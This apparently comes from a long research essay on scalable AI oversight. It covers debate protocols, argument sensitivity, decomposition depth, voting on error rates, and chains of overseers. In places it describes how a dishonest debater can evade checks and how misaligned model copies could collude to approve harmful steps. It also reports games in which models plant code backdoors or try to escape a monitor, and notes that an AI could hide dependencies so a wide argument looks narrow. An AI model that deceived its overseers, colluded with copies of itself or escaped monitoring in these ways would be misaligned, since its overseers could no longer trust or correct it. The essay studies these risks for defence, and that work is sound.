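| Tree A | 2, at each of 20 levels | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 4.8 million | 40 years |

For Tree B, sampling takes five hours, while reading every leaf would take eight years. For Tree A, ρ and q are both 2, so ρ^d equals the number of leaves and sampling saves nothing. Reading all the leaves once would take just under nine years, and sampling would take even longer because random runs keep returning to leaves the judge has already seen. Rearranging the tree doesn't help. With five levels and 16 sub-claims per claim, the sensitivity is 16 at each level, and 16^5 is again 1,048,576.

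The second and third rows suggest that an argument can include a few fragile steps without needing too many runs. One of these may be the unstable step that UK AISI expects in most computations, such as deciding what the question means. A mistake there would still ruin the whole argument, but guarding against it takes relatively few extra runs. If the top claim needs both the right interpretation and the evidence in Tree B, the extra split has a sensitivity of 2, and the judge needs about 588 runs instead of 293. This works only if the judge can check the interpretation. An argument needs too many runs when it has a long series of steps that all have to be right.

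However, these two rows assume that the rules set a separate limit for each level. Li and colleagues use one limit for all levels. If one honest split needs a limit of 50, a dishonest Alice can use splits with a sensitivity of 50 at every level, and the figure in the fourth row applies. So the overseer has to either know in advance where a good argument will be fragile or limit the product of the sensitivities.

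All the figures also assume that the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. If the judge instead errs at random on 1 leaf in 100, an honest Alice would lose at least once in 293 runs about 95 per cent of the time, so the judge could no longer reject her after one loss. For Tree B, the judge would have to distinguish an honest Alice, who loses 1 per cent of runs, from a dishonest one, who loses at least 2.5 per cent. This would take about 1,500 runs, or 25 hours, which may still be acceptable. For Tree A, the two rates differ by about one in a million, and telling them apart would take about 250 billion runs.

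### Why cleverer sampling can't help

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better under the same conditions, even if the checker can see the whole tree, choose each leaf in light of the answers so far, talk to Alice without limit, and get help from an honest Bob. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every node, a checker that is right 99 per cent of the time still needs at least 0.98 · ρ^d human judgements, which is 58 for Tree B and about 1,028,000 for Tree A.

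The reason is easiest to see in Tree A. However a checker chooses which half of the leaves to read, at least one leaf has no more than an even chance of being read. If the only false step is there, the checker misses it at least half the time. In Tree B, a liar must falsify at least 4,913 leaves to change the verdict. But many sets of leaves would work, and the proof shows that unless the checker reads about ρ^d leaves, there is at least one such set from which it is unlikely to read any leaf.

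The result depends on two conditions. The questions at the leaves must differ, because if they were all the same, one answer would settle everything. Human judgement must also be a black box, which the checker can consult but not look inside. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could get around this by reading the "code" of human judgement, but they leave open whether some weaker departure from the black-box assumption would help.

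The minimum includes both the judge's own judgements and those Bob has to obtain. If Bob can work out every answer in Tree A, he can find the false step, and the judge has to check only that one, as in doubly-efficient debate. When the steps are ordinary machine instructions, Bob can run a million of them in about a millisecond. So Tree A is hopeless only if its leaves need judgements that Bob can't easily predict.

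Sensitivity matters just as much when there is no opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* covers computations whose result never changes when a small fraction, ε, of the human answers change. A single AI can then prove its result to a verifier that asks about 1/ε questions, up to a constant factor, provided the AI can't break the cryptography involved. In Tree B, any 4,912 of the 970,299 leaves, about half a per cent, can change without affecting the top claim, so the verifier needs roughly 200 questions. In Tree A, changing even one answer affects the top claim. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that single-prover methods can't work for every computation that uses a black box. Intuitively, if every answer matters, the verifier has to check them all.

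Li and colleagues point out that this kind of robustness is the special case of low sensitivity in which every answer has the same weight. Neither method replaces the other, because the single-prover method needs the whole computation laid out as a circuit at the start, while in a debate Alice can invent the tree as she goes.

*How to Avoid Debate* suggests that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless answers, but it doesn't make Tree A easier to check. If 101 people judge each step, a liar has to misreport 51 answers out of about 106 million to hide one bad step, which is an even smaller fraction than one in a million. Redundancy helps if it adds more ways to support the conclusion, but asking more people about the same indispensable step doesn't do that.

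### True claims that fail the test

Both debate protocols need Alice's argument to be robust (to have low sensitivity) only when her claim is true. If she offers a fragile argument, Bob can assign low probabilities in prover-estimator debate, or reject the split under the later rules. An overseer who wrongly expects good arguments to be robust will therefore reject a lot of correct work, but this mistake won't lead them to approve false claims.

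Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this openly and describe it as a choice in favour of safety. They also state that Alice must be able to answer her own sub-claims and that q is constant. Li and colleagues are equally clear about ρ, d and the black-box assumption. Readers are more likely to miss how large 2^(3q) becomes for an ordinary literature review, and how badly a slightly unreliable judge affects deep trees.

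A rejection is also weak evidence about whether the claim is true. If Alice says that a program is safe and loses because her argument is too fragile, the overseer hasn't learned that the program is dangerous. There may be no robust argument for either answer. In that case, training gives the AI no reason to prefer the true one, and the overseer has to refuse such questions or find another way to check them.

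A strict limit on sensitivity would probably have rejected the honest arguments in the physics debates along with the obfuscated ones, because the honest arguments were long and an error in any one of many places could undermine them. The newer protocols stop the dishonest debater from winning, but they don't give the honest debater a way to win with the same material.

### Which arguments are fragile

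Mathematical proofs mostly resemble Tree A, since one invalid step invalidates the whole proof. There are exceptions, such as a theorem with several independent proofs, but each of those proofs is still fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate for the rest.

The claim that a program has no bugs is also like Tree A, while the claim that it has a particular bug is robust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that good tests can make the first kind of claim more like Tree B, because many tests together can show that the code probably works even if Bob doubts any single one. That seems reasonable for common faults, which would make several tests fail. It is less convincing for a fault that appears only with one unusual input, such as a password that a malicious author has built in. Every test might pass, and the claim that the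 tests cover everything important would itself be fragile.

Security claims can combine both forms. Suppose an attacker has to get past three separate barriers to reach the data. The data are safe if any one barrier holds, so all three answers would have to be wrong for the verdict to change. The sensitivity is only 1, and Bob can pick any barrier to examine, because if the data aren't safe, all three have failed. But a system with 1,000 routes in is secure only if every route is blocked, so its sensitivity is 1,000. Extra barriers make each route easier to defend, but don't reduce the number of routes to check.

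Reviews of empirical evidence are the best candidates for Tree B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be a small constant in empirical science and legal argument, where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. Their example is a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. The sampling argument doesn't require the studies to be independent. If they all rely on the same faulty data, Bob is more likely to pick a bad one, although a judge who can't recognise the fault will approve every study he picks.

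In a more evenly split review, with 55 of 99 in support at every level, ρ^d is about 770, and the judge needs some 3,500 runs, or 59 hours. Careful reviewers also usually weigh studies rather than count them. One large trial may outweigh twenty small ones, and if the conclusion depends on that trial alone, the trial makes the sensitivity at least 1, however many small studies agree with it. A single decisive trial still takes little time to check, since Bob would pick it every time. Reviews take long to check when they need many separate judgements to be right at once, for example about which studies to include, how to correct each one for bias and how to combine them.

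Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures the sensitivity of real arguments. Someone could estimate it by taking published reviews, safety assessments or code reviews, asking experts to divide them into sub-claims, and recording the smallest number that would have to be wrong to change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that researchers need to better understand when stable arguments exist, both for well-defined classes of problems and in messy practical debates.

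## How decomposition depth affects cost and error

The number of levels in a claim tree is easy to keep small, at least in theory. But each level multiplies the number of runs needed to catch a lie by ρ, which means more questions for the judge, and gives someone another chance to make a mistake. A shallow tree is therefore useful only if verdicts stay reliable from level to level.

### How many levels a task needs

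Splitting each claim in half keeps trees shallow, as in Tree A, and wider splits reduce the number of levels further. With 32 sub-claims per claim, four levels cover about a million leaves. Li and colleagues treat a depth proportional to log n as the standard case. The depth can also stay constant as the task grows, but then each claim splits into more and more sub-claims, which somebody has to combine.

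*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) studies models that call copies of themselves on sub-questions, each with its own limited working space, and proves a limit on what shallow trees of these calls can do. If the working space can grow polynomially with the length of the question and the depth is unlimited, such models can solve every problem solvable in exponential time. With constant depth, they can do no more than a single model that summarises its work as it goes. That still includes every problem in PSPACE, the class that idealised debate reaches, so the theorem doesn't rule out shallow trees for the tasks people are likely to delegate.

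### How errors build up

If the verdict at each level is right 98 per cent of the time, the chance that all the verdicts are right is about 94 per cent over 3 levels and 67 per cent over 20. If a task has a million steps that must all be right, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the task succeeds about 37 per cent of the time.

These figures assume that errors are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose a judge completely misunderstands 2 per cent of topics, gets every level wrong on those, and makes no other mistakes. All 20 verdicts are then right 98 per cent of the time. If each level is still wrong 2 per cent of the time but no two errors fall on the same topic, all 20 are right only 60 per cent of the time. For the million steps, the equivalent range is zero to 99.9999 per cent. Multiplication is therefore a fair guide for 20 levels, but for a million steps the result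 means little unless somebody has checked how the errors are related.

The error rate a judge needs also depends on how many verdicts count towards the result. To be right 95 per cent of the time on Tree A, a judge can get about 1 verdict in 390 wrong if only the 20 verdicts along one path count. If all the leaves count, as they do when workers evaluate the whole tree, the rate has to be about 1 in 20 million. Debate follows a single path, which protects against random mistakes much better than against predictable ones, because the opponent helps to choose the path. If a dishonest debater can predict which leaf the judge will get wrong, one such leaf anywhere in the tree may be enough to make the result wrong.

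The rule for combining answers can reduce the error rate at higher levels of the tree. In Tree B, if people judge every leaf and each judgement has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority under each source is wrong only about twice in 100,000 cases, because 66 of the 99 leaves are on the winning side. The two levels above remove practically all the remaining error. However, if everyone shares a misconception that makes them misjudge 17 of those 66 leaves, the majority is wrong every time, and asking more people doesn't help.

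### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the best demonstration that random errors are manageable. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs this takes 1,048,575 moves, one fewer than the number of leaves in Tree A. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six discs and almost never with more.

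Meyerson and colleagues used a separate language model call for each move. They gave the model only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it had to return the next move and the resulting position. They repeated the call for each move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p and all wrong calls give the same answer, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). The table applies this formula to a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong.

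| Votes ahead (k) | Chance that a given move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10^456 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

With a required lead of three votes, gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, completed the puzzle without a mistake. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

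The same method would help the judge who is right 98 per cent of the time at each of 20 levels. If errors are independent, requiring a lead of two votes at each level raises the chance that all 20 verdicts are right from 67 to 99 per cent. The number of judgements rises from 20 to about 42, so each extra level adds only about two.

The steps had to be small. Voting on longer steps would require several calls to produce exactly the same sequence of moves, which becomes very unlikely as the sequence grows. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the paper's cost formula implies that giving each call 10,000 moves instead of one would make the task roughly 15,000 times as expensive.

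Several features made the puzzle unusually suitable. The researchers knew the decomposition in advance and put the strategy in every prompt. The position of 20 discs is short enough to pass on in full, so no worker needed to know what had happened earlier. The players in the programming relay had no such summary. All the moves were about equally easy, and the error rate hardly changed as the number of discs grew. Votes were easy to count because answers could be checked for an exact match.

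The errors were also close to independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong both times. Meyerson and colleagues made the errors more independent by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from calls that had gone wrong. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers say that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can ruin a long task, and they leave open which important problems can be split into steps this simple.

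### When the same step fails every time

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where such steps are common. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two blocks of n coloured pieces each on a line by sliding and jumping. The swap takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 195 when n is 13. As in the earlier experiment, the models knew the best strategy and made one move per call.

Most moves had an error rate near zero, but on a few hard ones o4-mini was wrong more than half the time once n reached 12. GPT-5.2 had the same problem at n = 15. When the most common answer is wrong, voting makes the result worse. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time and always makes the same mistake, the right answer wins the vote 23 per cent of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and under 2 per cent of the time when it needs a lead of ten. With o4-mini, single-move calls failed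 beyond n = 11 even with voting, so a method that had completed a million moves of one puzzle could not complete 200 of another.

To fix this, they used slightly larger pieces. When the votes on a move disagreed, the model planned eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the system pooled these predictions. Planning ahead let the model detect when a move that looked good would cause problems later. With this change, o4-mini could solve the puzzle up to n = 13. The hard moves also differed considerably between models, which suggests that a mix of models would make fewer shared mistakes than many copies of one.

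In oversight, shared mistakes could be deliberate. The voters in both experiments were all trying to choose the right move, but copies of a misaligned model might all vote to accept a harmful step. Meyerson and colleagues hope that tiny steps would make this harder, because each agent sees little and developers can restrict what it does, but their experiment didn't test agents that try to cheat.

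### Film reviews, one step at a time

Moves in a puzzle are plainly right or wrong. Ought, which ran the programming relay, tried a similar approach on arguments in ordinary language in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues, January 2020).

An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, true or false, using sub-claims and short quotations. A different expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

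The judges never saw the review. At depth 0 they saw only the claim, and at depth 1 they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2 the claim rested on sub-claims, which rested on quotations. Each judge saw one step at a time, for example a single sub-claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

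The experiment produced 51 arguments and 2,722 judgements, with enough judgements on 49 of the arguments for the full analysis. At depth 0 the judges were guessing, with a median estimate of 50 per cent for both true and false claims. When they had to choose, they got 20 of the 51 right. The table shows the results at each depth with the settings Ought chose to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping at least 80 per cent of accepted claims true.

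| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who each see one step can apparently tell some good arguments from bad ones. But Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, separately for each depth, which inflated the results in all three rows. Even guessing scored 55 per cent this way. Under a more ordinary rule, where a step passed if the 25th percentile of its judgements was above 50 per cent, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones at depth 2. Ought describes the method as brittle, mainly because judges of the same step disagreed widely.

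In eight of the nine false claims that got through, judges had failed to notice that some key evidence was missing, and in eight a single step was too complicated, so the mistakes were not mostly random slips. In one argument, the claim was that a reviewer was pleased about the spread of a film's political statement. The sub-claims showed that he was pleased the film was spreading despite a ban in China, but none of them supported the part about the political statement, and what he admired was the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert couldn't point out this gap because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review. More judges of the same kind might well have missed it too.

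Some true claims failed because the evidence was spread across the review. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing what makes a film original without ever calling it original, so no short quotation shows that the reviewer thinks it is. Ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of the twelve rejections, and mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight.

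Ought lists many other limitations. Its employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, with instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. Some depth-2 judges saw more text than the depth-1 judges. Many participants judged several steps of the same argument, though Ought excluded judgements that participants said were influenced by earlier steps. The results also don't show that depth 2 is better than depth 1, the comparison that would matter most for deeper trees.

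Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually handle whole collections of books. This is demanding because every step must pass. Judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims, which averaged 4.2 steps each. If the steps are independent, each had about an 81 per cent chance of passing. A depth-5 tree with the same branching has about 152 steps, so at that rate roughly one true claim in 60 trillion would pass. To accept 90 per cent of true claims, judges would have to pass sound steps 99.93 per cent of the time. Simpler steps and better-chosen claims would help, and the strict settings explain some of the rejections. A debate would examine only five of the 152 steps, though an opponent would presumably lead the judge to one that looks bad.

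### Critiques of critiques

Another way to add levels is to have people evaluate evaluations. A manager may find it easier to compare two reports on a project than to inspect the project. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether each further level makes the task easier. In its scheme, a first-order critic sees two answers to a question, comments on them and gives its own answer. A second-order critic also sees two of those critiques, and so on.

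The first experiment used 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, 64 in each of five subjects. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 66 per cent for people answering alone to 83 per cent at the first order, 91 at the second and 94 at the third. On an English reading test it rose from 49 to 58, 61 and 67 per cent.

Much of the gain from higher-order critique comes from having more people work on each question. A third-order critique takes about as much work as seven separate answers, and a majority vote among seven answers reached 86 per cent accuracy in mathematics. The fairest test of an extra level is to compare it with a vote among critics one level below that takes the same total work. In this comparison, the second order gained 4.0 percentage points in mathematics and 2.6 in visual reasoning, but only between 0 and 1.0 in the other three subjects. The third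 order, which the researchers tried in two subjects, gained 2.6 points in mathematics and 4.2 in English, or about two or three questions out of 64.

For oversight, the more important case is people judging an AI that is better at the task than they are. Wen and colleagues used two versions of the Qwen2.5 model, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, on harder mathematics and English questions. The table gives the percentage of questions the human judges got right.

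| Questions and model | Alone | Seeing the AI's answers | Also seeing its critiques | Also seeing critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 44 | 53 | 56 | 55 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 44 | 69 | 70 | 66 |
| English, 7B | 34 | 59 | 67 | 64 |
| English, 72B | 34 | 67 | 64 | 72 |

The first level, seeing the AI's answers, helped a great deal. The second helped in three of four cases, and the third in only one. On this evidence, one or two levels are useful, but a third may not help.

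AI judges did worse, and in most conditions models that critiqued their own answers hardly improved on them at any order. An analysis of two small models suggests why. Given two wrong answers to critique, Gemma2 9B found the right one 13.6 per cent of the time. Given two wrong critiques at the second order, it did so 4.8 per cent of the time, and at the third order 2.7 per cent. Qwen2.5 14B did so less than 2 per cent of the time at every order. Further levels therefore almost never recover the right answer once both inputs are wrong. With one right and one wrong input, both models chose correctly only about half the time. Both models are weak by current standards, and none of the critics was trying to mislead.

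Li and colleagues mention large-scale training for mathematical reasoning that already uses two levels of critique, with one model critiquing a proof and another critiquing the critique.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) varied depth more directly in a small experiment, although its tasks involved reading long texts rather than overseeing another model. The models could write code to search a text and call copies of themselves on parts of it. At depth 2, those copies could make further copies. On a simple search task, DeepSeek v3.2 found the answer every time without copies, 85 per cent of the time at depth 1 and 70 per cent at depth 2. Its average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 89 and then 345. On a harder task, accuracy fell from 42 per cent at depth 1 to 34 per cent at depth 2. Kimi K2 did best on both tasks without copies.

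The increase in time is too large to be chance, but the evidence on accuracy is weak. Each figure comes from a single run on 20 questions, so the fall from 85 to 70 per cent is a difference of only three questions. Many failures were also trivial, such as returning a line of code instead of the answer. The models were not trained to work this way, and a second level might do less harm if they were.

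### Chains of overseers

Levels can also be models rather than claims. A trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, and if this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees a still stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often oversight would succeed at every step of such a chain.

Language models played four games, each between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among them. In Debate, the overseer is the judge. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious behaviour in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens.

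The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 91 per cent of the time. They compared skill at each game with general ability, which they took from a public ranking of chatbots. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more from general ability than the overseers did, mostly because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked, though these backdoors were no harder to spot.

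Engels and colleagues used these fits to calculate the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points stronger than the first overseer, with the best number of levels for each game. The chance was 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames. It was 51.7 per cent for Debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. The chances generally fall as the gap grows.

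The best number of levels depends on whether the game favours the overseer. In the simplest version of the model, each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides. The total ability gap, D, is split evenly across n levels, and an overseer has an advantage of E points over an opponent of equal ability. The opponent is therefore ahead by D/n − E at each level. Adding levels makes each contest easier for the overseer, but the chain holds only if the overseer wins at every level. The table shows the chance that the chain holds when D is 1,000.

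| Levels | No advantage | Advantage of 400 | Advantage of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% | 24% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 13% | 72% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 24% | 85% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 25% | 86% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 19% | 84% |

Going from one level to four helps a lot when overseers have a large advantage, but the exact number beyond four makes little difference. Without an advantage, extra levels only add places to fail. The same pattern holds in the fitted games. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where overseers gain more from ability than their opponents do, the best number of levels rises with the ability gap. In Backdoor Code, the best number is two over a certain range and then falls back to one.

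The researchers ran only single contests and calculated the results for these chains by multiplying the estimated probabilities. This assumes that the levels are independent and that a model which passes oversight is trustworthy. If a flawed model gets through at the second level and then favours models like itself, every later check may fail too. The figures also come from models that are well over a year old, playing simplified games in which they were prompted to misbehave. The figures are poor forecasts, but they suggest that a developer should measure whether the overseer has the easier job before deciding how many levels to build.

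## How many results a judge must consider together

The million-move puzzle suited short-lived workers because each needed to know only the position of the 20 discs. Many arguments have no such short description, and a late step may use results from throughout the earlier work. The dependency width can then be large even if the argument has few levels.

### Places on the table

Complexity theorists measure this with a game. The player draws an argument as a graph, with a point for each result and an arrow from each result to every later one that uses it directly. The player may put a pebble on a result only while everything it directly uses has a pebble, so premises can be pebbled at any time. The player may remove any pebble at any time, and wins by putting one on the conclusion. *Pebble Games, Proof Complexity, and Time-Space Trade-offs* (2013) defines the graph's pebbling price as the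 smallest number of pebbles with which the player can win. Paterson and Hewitt first studied the game in 1970, according to *Nullstellensatz Size-Degree Trade-offs from Reversible Pebbling* (2020), and others later used it to study how programs use registers, the few fast memory slots in a processor.

Each pebble represents one result the judge is considering. The judge can check a step only while considering all the results that step uses, and can drop any result that is no longer needed. Dependency width is one less than the pebbling price because it counts only the earlier results, not the one being checked.

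A chain is the easiest case. The judge checks line 2 using line 1, sets line 1 aside, checks line 3 using line 2, and so on. Even with a million lines, the judge never has to consider more than two at once, and the width is 1.

In a small tree, premises a and b give e, premises c and d give f, and e and f give the conclusion. The judge first considers a, b and e together to check e. The judge can then drop a and b, but must keep e while using c and d to check f. That makes four statements at once, so the width, which is one less, is 3. Each further level adds one statement, because the judge has to keep the result of one finished half while working on the other.

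Suppose instead that an argument has 100 lines, and each uses the line before it and the same lemma. The judge needs only the lemma and the previous line to check each new line, so the width is 2. A claim tree of this argument is much larger than its graph, because the tree needs a copy of the lemma and its proof under every line. If that proof has 1,000 lines, the graph has 1,100 lines and the tree has 100,100.

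| Argument, checked in full | Longest chain of inferences | Places | Dependency width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of a million lines | 999,999 | 2 | 1 |
| Tree with four premises | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Lemma that 100 lines use | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| One claim that rests directly on 12 results | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Tree A | 20 | 22 | 21 |
| Tree B | 3 | 296 | 295 |

The deepest argument here has the smallest width, and the shallow Tree B has the largest. Low branching doesn't guarantee a small width either. For example, if about a million spreadsheet cells form a triangle in which each cell uses the two below it, the bottom row has 1,413 cells and the width is also 1,413.

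Finding the width of a given graph can be extremely hard. The 2020 paper notes that estimating the pebbling price is PSPACE-hard, and *Inapproximability of the Standard Pebble Game and Hard to Pebble Graphs* (2017) shows that even approximating it can be hard. But an overseer may not need the exact figure. The AI can propose an order for checking its argument, and anyone who follows that order can count the places it takes. If the count never exceeds ten, ten places are enough. However, an AI that leaves an arrow out of the graph can make a wide argument look narrow.

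### What a summary costs

Tree B's figure of 296 is misleading, because the judge can find a majority by keeping a running tally instead of remembering 99 separate verdicts. The judge then needs five places: one for the tally at each of the three levels, one for the leaf in question and one for an updated tally. However, this adds about 970,000 small claims of the form "the tally is now 34 out of 50" to the argument, and its longest chain of inferences grows from 3 to nearly 300.

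A tally works because it keeps everything needed to decide a majority vote, but most summaries lose something. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of a speedometer, which turns a relation between distance and time into the position of a pointer. A driver who wants the current speed needs nothing else, but the pointer doesn't show how the speed would change if the same journey took longer.

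A summary lowers the width but adds the claim that it keeps whatever later steps will need. Suppose one clause of a lease gives a tenant 20 days to leave, and another defines a day as a working day. A summary that reads "20 days' notice" repeats the first clause accurately, but a judge who relies on it will set the date eight days too early. In a debate, if the opponent notices that the missing definition matters, they can point to it, and the judge then has to read only two clauses.

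### How many things people can relate at once

When there is a complete written record, the number of results that a single step uses still limits the judge's checking, but the width of the whole graph no longer does. In cross-examination, for example, the judge only looks up the disputed gate. A logic gate uses two results, but a step that means something to a person may use many more, and splitting it into smaller steps may destroy that meaning.

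In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues looked for the limit on how many variables people can process. They needed problems that people couldn't solve in parts, so they chose statistical interactions. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. This is a two-way interaction. It becomes three-way if the gap between carrot and chocolate is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, and four-way if the difference between iced and plain depends on whether the cakes are rich or low in fat.

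Thirty academics studied bar graphs of interactions between variables and completed sentences that described them. Their accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. On five-way interactions, they did no better than chance, although *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) says they were used to this type of data. One said afterwards, "I kept losing information." The researchers concluded that people can process at most about four variables together.

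In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) gave 86 students a version of the task without the five-way problems. Each problem had four possible answers, so guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. To keep the amount of reading equal, they compared one three-way interaction with two separate two-way ones, and one four-way interaction with two separate three-way ones. The percentages below combine both groups of students.

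| Problem | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 72% | 65 seconds |

Accuracy was 8 points lower when three variables interacted instead of two, and 12 points lower when four interacted instead of three, even though the amount to read was the same. The students could see the text and graphs until they answered, so they didn't have to remember the facts.

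This limit applies to variables that a person has to relate to one another. People can use hundreds of facts in a day's work by taking them a few at a time, and experience lets them treat several things as one, as when a baker thinks of creaming butter, sugar and egg as a single step. Even so, *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the capacity of young adults' central memory store at three to five meaningful items, and Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007) propose in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* that memory and reasoning have related limits.

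Adding judges can compensate for individual errors on a four-way problem. If errors were independent, a majority of 11 people who are each right 72 per cent of the time would be right about 94 per cent of the time. Adding judges doesn't help on a five-way problem, because people are guessing and a majority vote is no more accurate than one person's guess.

Halford worried more about people who don't realise they have passed the limit. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), he warns that a worker may switch to a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. If a judge did this, the verdict would look like any other. But the academics' confidence fell along with their accuracy, so asking judges how sure they are might expose some of these cases.

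### What notes can and can't do

Notes greatly reduce forgetting. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* cites experiments in which reminders reduced memory errors by a factor of ten or more. Notes help less when the difficulty lies in reasoning. In a pilot study, *Is the Correlation between Storage Capacity and Matrix Reasoning Driven by the Storage of Partial Solutions?*, people looked for the rules behind patterns of shapes and found an average of 28.9 out of 42 when they could record partial solutions, and 26.2 when they couldn't.

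Notes can also hinder a judge. Zhang and Wang (2009), in *An Exploration of the Relations between External Representations and Working Memory*, asked people to compare numbers when part of the information was displayed and part was in memory. The display made performance worse when the two parts didn't match well. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, found that when it was harder for people to look back at a pattern they were copying, they copied it less well but remembered it better. A judge who looks everything up may therefore be less likely to notice that page 900 contradicts page 12.

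Tools can do more than notes if they combine the variables for the judge. A statistics program can quickly test a five-way interaction, just as a speedometer combines distance and time into a speed. The judge then needs reasons to trust the program and to believe that its result answers the right question.

### Properties that no single part has

Some properties belong only to an output as a whole. Every function in a program can match its own description while the program gets its totals wrong, because some functions count in pounds and others in pence. Security flaws often arise this way too. Suppose one component lets any user upload files to a folder, which is safe if nothing runs them, and another runs every script in that folder on the assumption that only administrators can put scripts there. Someone who reviews either component alone will find nothing wrong, but together they let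 any user run code on the machine.

Once somebody has pointed to these two components, the judge has little to consider. But the claim that a system is secure covers every combination of components, and a system with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. At a minute each, one person working full time would need about four years to check the pairs and nearly 1,400 years to check the groups of three.

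With interfaces, reviewers can check each component separately instead of checking these combinations. An interface is a statement of what a component needs from the others and what they can rely on it to do. In the example, the second component's interface would include the rule that only administrators may put files in the folder. A reviewer who checks the first component against this rule will find the flaw without reading the second component's code. If one set of rules covers all 1,000 components and each check takes a minute, checking them all takes about 17 hours. But if the rules omit the folder, every component may pass despite the flaw.

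An invariant does the same for a long sequence of steps. It is a statement true at the start that stays true after every step, so it must be true at the end. Suppose a bank's ledger lists a million transfers, and an AI claims they created no money. The total in all the accounts depends on every transfer. But if each transfer takes from one account exactly what it adds to another, the total can't change. The judge can check a transfer by comparing two numbers, and an opponent who disputes the claim only has to name a transfer where they differ.

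The property that people care about often has to be strengthened before it can serve as the invariant. Suppose the claim is that no account was ever overdrawn. A transfer of £50 doesn't show whether the account had £50 in it, so the judge would need that account's whole history. If the ledger also records both accounts' balances after every transfer, the judge can check each transfer against the latest balances. The invariant is now that every recorded balance is correct and none is below zero. Someone has to think of recording these balances, which add two million numbers to the ledger.

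Finding the right invariant is usually the hardest part, because it must be strong enough to imply the desired property and every step must preserve it. No general procedure can find a checkable invariant for every program that has the desired property. The AI that wrote the program can do the searching, and the judge then checks that the invariant holds at the start, that every step preserves it, and that it implies what people wanted. The first two checks can be narrow and mechanical, but the third may again require the judge to consider many things together.

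Some properties may have no useful local rule. A report can mislead readers by what it leaves out even if every sentence in it is true. Checking each sentence won't reveal the omission, just as Ought's judges often failed to notice missing evidence. An opponent who has read all the source material can point out an important omission, but the claim that nothing important is missing still depends on all of that material.

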